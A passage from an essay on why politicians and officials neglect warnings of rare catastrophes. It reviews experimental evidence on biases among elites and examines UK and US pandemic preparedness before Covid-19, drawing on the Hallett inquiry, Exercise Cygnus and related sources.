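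A pessimistic view of voters is common among politicians elsewhere. King's College London's *Politicians hold 'pessimistic view' of voters' capabilities* (2024) describes interviews with almost 1,000 politicians in several countries, who tended to think voters care more about the short term than the long term. Citizens had a more favorable view of voters, but this does not show that the politicians were wrong.

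If politicians do misjudge voters, elections might remove some of those who do. Hug, Varone and colleagues studied representatives in Belgium, Canada and Switzerland in *The role of politicians' perceptual accuracy of voter opinions in their reelection*, and found that those who judged voters' opinions more accurately were more likely to be reelected. But representatives in safe positions were less accurate. A politician would also probably struggle to learn that voters reward prevention if no colleague had tried publicising it.

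Swedish evidence shows a stronger effect of elections, though not always in the expected direction. In *Do voters' biases impede future-oriented policy-making?*, Cronert and Nyman (2023) sought honest answers about electoral motives by giving local politicians a list of possible drawbacks of a new bike path and asking how many, but not which, would reduce their support. For a random half, the list also included work starting only after the next election. That group's average count was 0.175 higher, which implies that about 17 per cent of politicians were less willing to back a project that voters would not see before the election. The effect was more than three times as large among politicians whose re-election was very uncertain as among those sure of it.

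Yet the politicians in the same survey thought that a governing coalition in need of votes was more likely to increase public investment than to cut it. Investment in Swedish municipalities does rise when an election is close. Voters can see a bike path as soon as the digging starts, so even an official with a short horizon has a reason to build one. He has less reason to pay for a stockpile of masks or a team that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, because voters see little of either unless something goes wrong.

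### When the danger is due within a term or two

The danger considered so far has been a small annual risk spread over decades. Some AI warnings place the danger within a few years, which changes the calculation. The table compares the sea wall's 1 per cent annual risk with a risk of 10 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Chance that the disaster strikes within | 1% a year | 10% a year |
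|---|---|---|
| 2 years (a US House term) | 2.0% | 19% |
| 4 years (a presidential term) | 3.9% | 34% |
| 6 years (a Senate term) | 5.9% | 47% |
| 8 years (two presidential terms) | 7.7% | 57% |
| 30 years | 26% | 96% |

The higher figure implies a one-in-three chance of disaster before the end of a president's first term. He could not count on leaving it to a successor, so a short electoral horizon would explain little of his inaction. He would be more likely to doubt the forecast or his ability to do anything about it. Extinction would remove the threat of losing an election, as in Wiener's account of underdeterrence, but most politicians presumably fear death more than losing office.

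Officials find it no easier to get credit for preventing a catastrophe when it is predicted to come soon. If the president restricts AI and four years pass quietly, his opponents can point out that nothing happened, which was the more likely outcome even if the risk was 10 per cent a year. They can also do this sooner than with a thirty-year warning, because a warning about the next three years can look wrong by the next election. The costs of the restrictions fall within the same term, on companies that know whom to blame. An official who only half believes the warning may therefore still find it safer to wait.

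If elections hold officials back, those who are retiring or have years left to serve should be more willing to act on AI warnings than colleagues in a close race. The Canadian survey gives some reason to doubt that the time left before an election matters much, although replacing a bridge is a far more familiar decision than restricting a new technology.

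## Whether officials share these biases and institutions correct them

Most of the experiments described so far tested students or members of the public, and officials might do better. Many officials have years of practice in weighing costs against benefits, they usually decide in groups, and the law often requires them to explain their decisions in writing. Premise 2 of the argument is that officials make the same errors anyway, and that their institutions do not correct them.

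### Politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave the same decision tasks to sitting politicians in three countries and to samples of citizens. According to *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, 154 politicians completed the first task in 2014, and between 336 and 382 completed each of the others in 2015.

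The first task tested framing, the effect of describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses. It used a problem devised by Tversky and Kahneman, in which a disease will kill 600 people if nobody acts. One programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Half the participants read a version that described the outcomes as deaths instead, so under the first programme 400 people die.

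When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 41 per cent of politicians chose the gamble, compared with 80 per cent when they were described in terms of deaths. The figures for citizens were 36 and 71 per cent. The wording therefore shifted politicians' choices by 39 percentage points and citizens' by 35, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the two versions describe identical outcomes, letting the wording affect the choice is an error whichever programme is better.

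Another task concerned a government loan scheme that had cost $500 million and returned either $450 million or $300 million, depending on the version of the task. The department running it wanted a further $100 million to recover the shortfall. Among politicians, 84 per cent voted to continue, compared with 71 per cent of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency among politicians to keep funding a failing scheme because of the money already spent on it.

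This result is less convincing than the one on framing. The department also projected that the extra $100 million would come back in full. A politician who believed this projection had a good reason to vote yes, because they would expect to put in $100 million and get back $150 million or $300 million. And if past losses were the reason for the votes, support should have been higher after the larger loss, but it was slightly lower in both groups.

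Politicians were also more attached than citizens to whichever policy the researchers described as the status quo. This is the study's closest finding to normalcy bias, though it concerns preferences rather than expectations. Politicians and citizens were similarly patient on average.

The politicians were volunteers, and those in Canada were not typical of parliament. The governing Conservatives held 54 per cent of the seats in the House of Commons but made up only 22 per cent of the MPs who took part in the second round. Researchers have since recruited politicians elsewhere, including for a behavioural experiment in France (Brunetti and Pourieux, 2025, *Representative Policy-Makers?*).

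### Comparing elites with the public

In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer published a review of studies that had run the same experiment on political elites and ordinary people. The elites included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. He compared how strongly each of 162 experimental treatments affected the two groups. After he corrected for the number of tests, the effects differed significantly in only 19 cases, or about 12 per cent.

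The correction is needed because some of the 162 comparisons would otherwise look significant by chance. But a finding of no difference is informative only if the treatment affected at least one of the groups, since two groups that both ignore a treatment will look alike even if they think differently. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, set aside 23 treatments that they considered placebos, non-political or only checks. Of the other 139, only 28 had a significant effect on the public and 30 on the elites.

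Of the 30 treatments that did affect elites, 19 affected the public differently. That share probably exaggerates the gap, because selecting treatments with large effects on elites also selects some whose effects were large by chance. Still, Kertzer's conclusion that elites and the public respond alike is less secure than it would seem from his 12 per cent figure alone.

The evidence that elites respond like the public is stronger for well-established psychological biases, the kind of error that matters here, than for other responses. Guntermann and Lenz combined similar treatments into 90 comparisons, 24 of which concerned these biases. Before correction for the number of tests, elites and the public differed in 5 of those 24, compared with 27 of the other 66. This fits the framing result from the three parliaments. Political experience may change how people respond to many things, but there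 is little sign that it removes these biases.

In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), Kertzer also attributes many differences in political attitudes between elites and the public to the demographic makeup of elites rather than their expertise. An older, better-educated group will differ from the public even if none of its members has studied the issue.

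### What federal employees would pay for a larger benefit

The most direct evidence on officials concerns scope insensitivity. In *Understanding and increasing policymakers' sensitivity to program impact*, Toma and Bell (2024) asked US federal employees how much they would pay for government programmes of different sizes (the working paper, Toma and Bell 2022, gives the details). They invited 1,469 people whose jobs involved evidence about programmes, and 191 from 22 agencies completed the survey. The main result comes from 190 of them, because one person missed the baseline questions through a technical fault. The most common pay grade was GS-14, the second-highest on the general scale.

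Each participant read short descriptions of six hypothetical programmes, such as a scheme to care for people with Alzheimer's disease. Each description gave the number of people reached, how long the effects lasted and what the programme achieved. For each programme, participants chose the highest cost at which they would support funding it, from less than $1,000 to $1 billion.

Toma and Bell combined the three features into one measure of impact. Suppose an advertisement for a health group reaches a million people and gets 10 per cent of them to click, and one in 100 of those who click joins for a year. The impact is 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1,000 person-years of membership. Different participants saw versions of the same programme whose impact differed by a factor of up to 1,000.

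The elasticity of their valuations was 0.33. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, the government's own summary, gives a 90 per cent range of 0.21 to 0.45. An elasticity of 0.33 means that doubling a programme's impact raises its value to officials by about 26 per cent. A programme with 1,000 times the impact, at the upper end of the range tested, seems to them about ten times as valuable (1,000 to the power 0.33 is roughly 10).

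Toma and Bell ran a similar experiment with 500 members of the American public.

| Elasticity of valuations to | Federal employees | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Overall impact | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| How long the effects last | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Number of people reached | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Type of outcome | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The overall difference between officials and the public was not statistically significant. Officials were, if anything, less sensitive to the number of people reached, the feature that matters most for a warning of mass death, but this difference could also be due to chance. At an elasticity of 0.24, a programme that reaches 1,000 times as many people seems only about five times as valuable.

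### Whether the officials were making a mistake

A low elasticity is not necessarily an error, since an official may value launching a new programme whatever its size, or have a budget too small for the largest ones. Toma and Bell therefore tested whether people would answer differently when the programmes were easier to compare. If they did, their first answers probably didn't reflect a considered view of what the programmes were worth.

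One decision aid showed two versions of a programme side by side. The other, an "impact calculator", showed the annual cost per person helped for each price on the list, which participants could have worked out themselves. The side-by-side display raised the elasticity by 0.26 and the calculator raised it by 0.20. Taken together, the two conditions raised it by 0.20, from 0.33 to 0.53.

At 0.53, a programme with 1,000 times the impact seems about 39 times as valuable. The aids therefore reduced the insensitivity but left much of it in place, though some of what remained may reflect real preferences. They worked mainly by lowering how much officials valued weak programmes. If the same happened in disaster planning, a comparison might make small projects look worse without making officials more willing to pay for protection against a catastrophe.

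The effect also did not carry over when officials next valued a programme without the aid, so a government would have to include the comparison in every decision instead of training people once.

Individuals varied widely in how sensitive they were to impact. The most sensitive quarter raised their valuations almost in proportion to impact, while the least sensitive quarter gave nearly the same value to programmes whose impacts differed by a factor of 1,000. Some of this spread must be noise, since each person gave only six answers. But officials were more sensitive when the programmes came from their own policy area. This is a reason to expect worse judgement about unprecedented catastrophes, since hardly anyone in government has relevant experience.

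Most participants were recruited through officials responsible for evaluation or evidence, and many knew that this was why they had been invited, so they may have paid more attention to impact than other officials would. On the other hand, the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* points out that the survey captured first impressions, while real funding decisions usually take longer. Participants also had to assume that each programme would work as described, so the experiment did not test how officials respond to a small probability of an enormous loss.

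### When a group cancels its members' errors

Suppose nine advisers estimate the damage from a flood. The true figure is $900 million, and each adviser is off by about $300 million, some too high and some too low. If their errors are independent, the average of the nine estimates will typically be off by about $100 million. But if all nine use an old map that leaves out a district where the damage would be $200 million, their average will be about $200 million too low, and adding more advisers who use the same map will not correct that error.

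Suppose each estimate contains a shared error *b* and an independent error with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of the average of *n* estimates is then *b*² + σ²/*n*. A bias shifts people's estimates in the same direction, so it is part of *b*. A larger group reduces only the second term and leaves the bias unchanged.

In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites with surveys of 13,687 members of the American public. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. Because they shared this error, consulting more of them to correct for individual mistakes would have increased confidence in the wrong answer.

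Group discussion could correct errors that averaging cannot, if one member notices what the others missed and persuades them. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) tested whether groups are less prone to several biases linked to aggressive foreign policy, including the tendency to undervalue an offer because an opponent made it. In three large experiments, groups showed these biases about as strongly as individuals did. Hierarchy made little difference, and diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, said in Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges the idea of groups as a "panacea".

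These experiments suggest that a cabinet will not necessarily correct its members' biases, but they did not test normalcy bias or the absurdity heuristic. A group might do better with an error that one informed person can easily expose. For instance, anyone who knows the geological record of tsunamis can tell a committee that its records are too short.

### Groupthink and filtering

Groups can also make errors worse. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term groupthink in 1972 for the tendency of a close-knit group to value agreement so highly that its members stop examining alternatives properly. His best-known example was President Kennedy's decision to support the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser who had opposed the plan in private, later blamed himself for saying so little in the meetings.

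Members of a group affected by groupthink may talk themselves out of their doubts, whereas the students in the pluralistic ignorance experiment hid their confusion. A confidential survey of the group might therefore not reveal any doubts. Janis recommended that leaders hold back their own opinions at first, invite outside experts and assign someone to argue against the favoured plan.

His evidence came from a small number of decisions whose outcomes he already knew, and someone who knows that a decision ended in disaster can easily see too much agreement in the meeting that produced it. A group may also agree because the evidence is strong. Groupthink remains a popular diagnosis among official investigators, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry applied it to British pandemic planning. To distinguish groupthink from ordinary agreement, an investigator would need to show that members had doubts or contrary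 evidence and that pressure to agree kept these out of the decision.

Many warnings never reach the meeting where officials would discuss them. If a warning has to pass through four layers of staff, and each layer passes on 70 per cent of the warnings it receives, only 24 per cent get through (0.7⁴), even if nobody is especially dismissive. Some filtering is necessary because no minister would have time to read every warning, and it works well if staff can tell good warnings from bad ones. That is harder when they have little time for a subject, as is the case with lawmakers' staff and AI.

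In a talk about 2,881 foreign policy discussions between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, Kertzer (2022) argued that advisers' attitudes to the use of force shaped what the country did. If that is right, a president who doesn't have a particular bias can still be influenced by it through the advisers he appoints.

Institutions can also correct errors by comparing predictions with results. Briscese and List (2024) found that policymakers who had been too optimistic about a programme revised their views when they saw the evidence, but then showed less demand for further experiments. Officials don't have this kind of feedback before a catastrophe happens for the first time.

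### Written reasons and cost-benefit analysis

American agencies must follow two procedures that might reduce bias. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires them to give reasons for their rules, and since 1981 presidents have required a cost-benefit analysis of major ones. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argued in 2000 that cost-benefit analysis could counteract cognitive biases.

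*Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?* (Chen and Libgober, 2021) tested both procedures on national samples of ordinary Americans. One experiment used Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem but did not describe the disease as Asian. A second asked 4,679 supporters of the two main parties about a $15 billion highway that either Democrats or Republicans had proposed. The third asked 1,171 people whether the government should spend $30 million to extend crop insurance, which would create either 500 or 2,500 jobs.

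Before choosing, some participants had to write a few sentences explaining their view, some had to do a simple cost-benefit calculation, and some had to do both. The highway would save half an hour on each of 10 billion trips, so those doing the calculation stated what half an hour was worth to them, multiplied it by 10 billion and subtracted the cost. Anyone who valued the half hour at more than $1.50 would find the road worth building, whichever party had proposed it.

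The table shows how much each manipulation changed people's choices without a cost-benefit calculation, and how each procedure altered that effect.

| | Effect without the calculation | Change from calculation | Change from written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: lives saved or deaths | 28 points | −9.5 points | −4.4 points |
| Party: own side or other side | 30 points | −10.9 points | none |
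| Scope: 2,500 jobs or 500 | 0 points | +5.3 points | +10.1 points |

A fall in the effect of framing or party means less bias, and a rise in the effect of scope means that people responded more to the number of jobs. The calculation clearly reduced the effects of framing and party, but chance could explain its effect on scope. Chance could also explain the effect of written reasons on framing, and their effect on scope was borderline statistically significant.

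Procedures can therefore help, but they leave much of the bias in place. Even people who did both showed a framing effect of about 13 points and a party effect of about 20 points. The reduction in the party effect seemed to come from attempting the calculation, whether or not people got it right.

The scope result is harder to interpret because there is no correct difference in support between the two schemes. At $30 million, the smaller scheme costs $60,000 per job and the larger one $12,000. Someone who considers $60,000 a fair price could reasonably support both. Toma and Bell's method measures sensitivity better because participants state how much a programme is worth, not just whether they would approve it.

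Agencies employ specialists who spend months on an analysis, so they may gain more from the procedure than survey participants did. But the requirement applies when an agency proposes a major rule. An agency that ignores a warning and proposes nothing usually doesn't have to do an analysis, so the procedure does little to catch warnings that were wrongly ignored.

A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which Chen and Libgober cite, found that having to justify a decision can increase bias when one choice is easier to defend than the other. An official who expects to face a hostile committee may find it easier to defend spending on last year's flood than on a danger that sounds far-fetched.

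### What researchers have measured in officials

The evidence for Premise 2 is uneven. Researchers have tested some of the four notions in officials but rely on officials' past behavior for the others.

| | Measured in officials? | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normalcy bias | No | Politicians' attachment to the status quo; NASA staff's judgements of near misses |
| Absurdity heuristic | No | Accounts of embarrassment over asteroids |
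| Scope insensitivity | Yes, for ordinary programmes | Federal employees' valuations |
| Short electoral horizons | Partly | Surveys of local politicians in Canada and Sweden |

Inferring a bias from conduct can easily become circular. An observer may conclude that an official who ignored a warning has normalcy bias, and then cite normalcy bias to explain why he ignored it. General results on framing make it plausible that officials also share the two unmeasured biases, but do not show how strong those biases are.

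An experiment could test directly whether officials have these biases. In *What policymakers want* (2026), participants choose which of two programmes they would recommend, while details such as the cost or the size of the trial behind each programme vary at random. A similar experiment could give officials two disaster warnings with the same stated probability and death toll, and vary whether such a disaster had happened before and how strange it sounded. If officials consistently gave less money to address the unprecedented or strange-sounding disaster, that would be much better evidence of bias than their past conduct. The researchers would also have to ask whether participants believed the stated probability, because an official might reasonably trust a figure less when no record of past cases supports it.

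## Pandemic preparedness before Covid-19

British and American officials ranked a pandemic among the most serious dangers their countries faced, but failed to prepare for Covid-19. The best evidence of how this happened comes from Britain, because a public inquiry there, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, could force officials to testify and hand over documents.

Covid-19 was only partly unprecedented. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed about 228,000 people in the UK, and the one of 1968 to 1970 killed about 37,500. But no coronavirus was known to have caused a pandemic, although one may have caused the "Russian flu" of 1889, and no British government had ever ordered the whole population to stay at home. Officials used the base rate of past pandemics to estimate the risk of another. Hallett found in *Module 1 report* (2024) that when Matt Hancock became health secretary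 in July 2018, a senior civil servant told him that pandemic influenza was the government's highest risk. The civil servant put the chance at 3 per cent in any year, because there had been three pandemics in the twentieth century, and the deaths in a "reasonable worst case" at 750,000.

### Two scenarios and the gap between them

Civil servants in the Cabinet Office kept a classified assessment of the emergencies that could strike the UK, and published a version of it as the National Risk Register. For infectious disease, they used two scenarios. The first was an influenza pandemic, and the second was an outbreak of some other new disease, which they assumed would stay small.

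| Year of assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The UK's 2019 National Security Risk Assessment put deaths in a reasonable worst case at 820,000 for an influenza pandemic and 200 for an outbreak of an emerging infectious disease. By June 2023 the UK had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19, about a quarter of the influenza figure and more than a thousand times the figure for an emerging disease.

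The smaller figure came from SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. The experts who advised the health department in 2013 thought another outbreak on that scale was likely, but warned that they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger one. The department still used SARS as its only model. The flood-plain residents in Kates's interviews made a similar mistake about floods. SARS stayed small partly because infected people rarely passed it on before they had symptoms, so hospitals could find and isolate them. A new coronavirus might spread from people who felt well, as Covid-19 did.

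Hallett disagreed with witnesses who called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hindsight may have influenced both her and the expert who told her in 2023 that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet", but some of the evidence dates from before the pandemic. In 2003 the virologist Philip Mortimer wrote that nobody should assume another SARS outbreak would be controllable, and recommended more laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds. In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) listed SARS among its research priorities, along with MERS, a deadlier coronavirus disease first identified in Saudi Arabia in 2012, and "Disease X", a pathogen that nobody had yet discovered.

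Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit responsible for the assessment, said her unit lacked the capacity to plan for many different pandemics. That is a fair reason not to cover every possibility, but one more scenario, with an unknown virus that spread as easily as influenza, would probably have exposed the gap.

### A plan to cope with the deaths

The UK's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. In it, officials assumed that half the population would fall ill with influenza and that 2.5 per cent of those people would die if no treatment worked. In a population of 67 million, that would be 837,500 deaths. They aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as fifteen weeks. They did not plan to stop the virus, because they thought it would almost certainly spread whatever the government did.

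Hancock later called this a "flawed doctrine" and a bigger error than preparing for the wrong virus, although he had been responsible for the strategy for eighteen months before the pandemic. The assumption was easier to defend for influenza, which can pass from one person to the next within two or three days, leaving little time to trace contacts. But officials also expected to adapt the strategy to other diseases, including SARS. Nobody revised it between 2011 and 2020, and the government in effect abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived.

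At least one senior adviser had objected to the neglect of prevention. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister, David Cameron, in October 2013. He said that officials used the risk assessment fairly well to plan how to handle emergencies, but unevenly to prevent them. He made the same point to Cabinet Office officials twice in 2014, and told the inquiry that he had begun to sound like a broken record.

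### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

In February 2016 health officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS in Exercise Alice. The scenario grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. The participants asked how South Korea had handled a real outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced twelve actions, including a plan to scale up testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

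The Department of Health never assigned these actions to anyone. Its most senior civil servant, Christopher Wormald, said officials had partly carried out some of them, but nobody completed the paper on South Korea or the planning for quarantine. The department also paused a separate study of quarantine in East Asia to free staff for other work.

Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. More than 950 people took part over three days to test systems "to the extreme", according to the UK government's *Annex A* (2020). The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths, so nobody could practise stopping it early. Officials asked the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives. He refused, and officials later wrote new rules for making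 such decisions.

The government published the official report four years later as Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020). *Annex B* contained 22 detailed lessons and concluded that the UK's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic.

At a committee meeting on pandemic influenza in February 2017, ministers, including the new prime minister, Theresa May, agreed that officials should consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, plan for several kinds of pandemic and look at more radical ways to control transmission. All of this would have been useful in 2020. But nobody mentioned the main conclusion of Cygnus, and the committee never met again. Two months later, the new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board left all three ideas out of its work plan.

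### Why the work stalled

The board was supposed to finish its work by early 2018, but it fell behind and then did not meet for a year from November 2018. The small staff who planned for emergencies had moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Officials did hold another influenza exercise, Pica, in September 2018. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Final Exercise Report* (2023) notes that Pica covered primary care, which Cygnus had left out.

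In October 2020 ministers told Parliament that they had accepted all 22 recommendations from Cygnus and acted on each (Parallel Parliament, 2020), but a progress table from June 2020 showed 14 of the 22 as incomplete. Both can be true, because a department can act on a recommendation without completing it. Officials had drafted an emergency powers bill, which they adapted for Covid-19, and had done some work on managing large numbers of deaths. They had not finished planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care.

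Pausing the work was not obviously irrational. With a 3 per cent annual risk of a pandemic, a one-year pause had about a 97 per cent chance of doing no harm, whereas a no-deal exit was a serious possibility with a fixed date. But the work was already late. Hammond had complained in August 2017 that the programme lacked resources, and Hallett concluded that it would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer. Preparing for Brexit also had some benefits. The government recruited about 15,000 extra staff, whom it could redeploy in the pandemic, and learned more about medical supply chains.

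### Groupthink and independent challenge

Hallett concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" and blamed this partly on groupthink. Officials and their advisers had agreed that the country was well prepared and that planning for influenza would be enough for any pandemic. They had also failed to study in advance how to suppress an outbreak without drugs or vaccines.

Many witnesses, including Cameron, Hunt and the former chancellor George Osborne, also blamed groupthink. The diagnosis is convenient for people who were in charge, because it spreads the blame across everyone who agreed with them. Two witnesses rejected it: Jenny Harries, the head of the UK Health Security Agency, and Claas Kirchhelle, an expert on the history of public health. Hallett acknowledged that the word on its own only describes an outcome.

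Much of the testimony points to narrow instructions rather than pressure to agree. Members of NERVTAG, the committee that advised on respiratory viruses, said officials set them tasks that left little time for anything else. Andrew Pollard, who chaired the vaccination committee, said that as far as he knew, the department had never asked it to consider planning for a pandemic other than influenza. Walport raised concerns, but little changed.

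Hallett recommends that governments use red teams, groups of outsiders who look for flaws in a plan. She also wants an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness and assess it, since departments had assessed themselves. These proposals would help only if the outsiders could choose what to examine. Expert "challenge groups" had already contributed to the risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019, but members of at least one group had little say in what they reviewed, and all three assessments kept the gap between the two scenarios.

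### The lost month

Officials' confidence in their plans did more harm once the virus appeared. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, compiled by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University, ranked the United States first for preparedness and the UK second. Matt Hancock, the UK health secretary when the pandemic began, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that Public Health England repeatedly reassured him that the risk to the British population was very low.

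In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025, Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month". By then, the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland knew that up to 80 per cent of the population could catch the virus in the reasonable worst case, according to her remarks quoted by KION. Yet the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired no meetings of the Cobra emergency committee that month, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that the inquiry partly blamed "misleading assurances" from the health department.

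Models suggest that a lockdown on 16 March, a week earlier than the actual one, would have halved deaths in the first wave. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that Hallett also thought earlier voluntary measures might have made a lockdown unnecessary. Both claims depend on assumptions about how people would have behaved, so they are less certain than the finding that governments were slow.

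Normalcy bias explains February 2020 more plausibly than it explains the years of planning, because officials still reacted slowly when the danger was no longer hypothetical. But a minister who judged the chance of a pandemic correctly could also have stayed calm because he wrongly thought the country was ready.

### American plans

The United States began planning earlier and spent heavily. From 2003 the H5N1 avian influenza virus spread through poultry in Asia and killed about half the people known to have caught it. In the summer of 2005 President George W. Bush read *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic, and told his homeland security adviser that the country needed a plan. Hurricane Katrina, which struck that August, gave him another reason to fear being caught unprepared. In November he published a national strategy and asked Congress for $7.1 billion. Congress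 approved $3.8 billion in December and more in 2006.

Bush acted on a warning about a disaster that few living Americans could remember. A vivid book seems to have helped persuade him, as the availability heuristic would predict. He also could not run for president again, so he had less to lose if voters gave him no credit for prevention.

British planners thought a pandemic was almost impossible to slow, but American planners disagreed. They studied how different cities had fared in 1918, and in 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published guidance on closing schools and keeping people apart until a vaccine was ready. The United States still had one of the highest death rates among rich countries in 2020, so correcting the "flawed doctrine" in its plans would not have been enough to protect the UK. American officials had also never replaced most of the about 85 million respirator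 masks that the federal stockpile sent out during the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

The best-known American dispute is about the National Security Council, which coordinates policy for the president. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, President Obama's staff set up a council directorate for global health security and biodefence. In May 2018, under President Trump, the directorate's head left and the national security adviser, John Bolton, merged it with directorates that worked on weapons of mass destruction.

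Two former officials, each defending their own record, disagreed in the Washington Post in March 2020 about the effect of merging the White House's pandemic directorate with others. Beth Cameron, who had run the directorate under Obama, argued that its closure contributed to the slow response to Covid-19 because the White House had lost a team dedicated to spotting outbreaks and getting departments to act. Tim Morrison, who had run the merged directorate, replied that the biodefence work had continued and was stronger for being combined with related subjects. The merger did remove a senior official whose main job was pandemics, but nobody can say whether that person would have persuaded the president to act sooner. Earlier presidents had also dropped and revived similar posts, which suggests that interest faded between outbreaks whichever party was in power.

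From January to August 2019 the US health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which travellers brought a new influenza virus home from China. The imaginary virus infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. According to a draft report that the New York Times published in March 2020, federal agencies were unsure who was in charge, states struggled to get equipment, and the country could not make enough protective gear. The draft was dated October 2019, so officials had about three months to act on it before the first reports from Wuhan. British officials had more than three years after Cygnus, so their inaction is stronger evidence of neglect.

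### South Korea and Taiwan

By the end of 2020, official counts put Covid-19 deaths at more than 1,000 per million people in both the UK and the United States, compared with fewer than 20 in South Korea and fewer than one in Taiwan. After an outbreak of MERS in 2015, South Korea had added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly expand testing. Taiwan, which had been among the places hit hardest by SARS, restricted travel in early 2020, traced people who might have been exposed and required them to quarantine.

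The UK had much of the same information as South Korea and Taiwan. In June 2003, after its first SARS case, officials held an exercise that pointed to the importance of contact tracing, quarantine, border checks and protective equipment. Two years later, the Health Protection Agency reported that tracing and quarantine had controlled SARS abroad without a vaccine or a rapid test. But the UK had only one confirmed case and no deaths. South Korea and Taiwan seem to have built more capacity because they had suffered the outbreaks themselves.

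Experience of SARS does not fully explain how well countries handled Covid-19. By the end of 2020, New Zealand, which had almost no experience of SARS, had lost about five people per million to Covid-19, while Canada, where SARS had killed more than 40 people, had lost about 400 per million. Most of the masks that Ontario stockpiled after SARS had expired before Covid-19 arrived. Taiwan and New Zealand are islands, and South Korea's only land border is closed, so all three could control arrivals more easily than most countries. Taiwan's government also had political reasons to distrust China's early reports. With so few countries to compare, nobody can reliably separate the effects of experience, geography and politics.

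Officials can also draw the wrong lesson from experience. The 2009 swine flu pandemic caused 457 officially recorded deaths in the UK, far fewer than officials had planned for. Hallett thinks it gave governments a false sense of security, much as lucky escapes reassured people in the near-miss experiments.

### How the four notions fit the record

British officials believed the warnings and ranked a pandemic as the top risk on paper. They failed because they considered too few kinds of pandemic and did not provide the laboratories, staff and equipment their plans needed. Cognitive bias explains some of these failures better than others.

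The scenarios officials chose to plan for are consistent with normalcy bias. Officials expected pandemics, but they expected the next one to resemble an earlier influenza pandemic and any new coronavirus to behave like SARS. Hallett agrees that influenza was, and still is, the biggest predictable threat from disease, so it was reasonable to plan for it first, but much less reasonable to plan for no other kind of pandemic.

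The absurdity heuristic explains little, because officials did not find a pandemic ridiculous. They may, however, have found some of the remedies unthinkable. Osborne said that, as far as he knew, no Western treasury had planned for asking everyone to stay at home for months. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said it would have been very surprising for a scientific committee to propose a lockdown between emergencies unless a senior politician had asked. Officials may have rejected the idea because it sounded bizarre, but such a costly and restrictive policy would have been hard to raise anyway.

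The ranking shows little sign of scope insensitivity, since officials put influenza at the top with a scenario of hundreds of thousands of deaths. It is harder to judge whether they gave it enough money, because a budget that looks far too small for the worst case might look adequate for a pandemic of average historical severity. If every pandemic were as bad as the worst case, a 3 per cent annual risk would mean an average of 22,500 deaths a year. The three pandemics behind the 3 per cent figure killed about 270,000 people in the UK over the century, or 2,700 a year.

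Hallett recommends giving less weight to likelihood so that planners do not neglect rare disasters. She is right that planners should not ignore a danger just because they cannot estimate its probability. But planners who ignored likelihood could not choose among the countless disasters that could kill many people. False alarms are also expensive. In 1976, the United States vaccinated millions of people against a swine flu pandemic that did not occur.

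Electoral incentives may help explain why the government prioritised other work over preparation. A 3 per cent annual risk gives a 14 per cent chance of a pandemic within a five-year parliament, so most ministers could expect to leave office before one struck. Official papers are a poor test of this explanation because ministers rarely record electoral motives. Secrecy further weakened the incentive to prepare. The government did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, so voters could not have known about the gaps it identified.

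### After Covid-19
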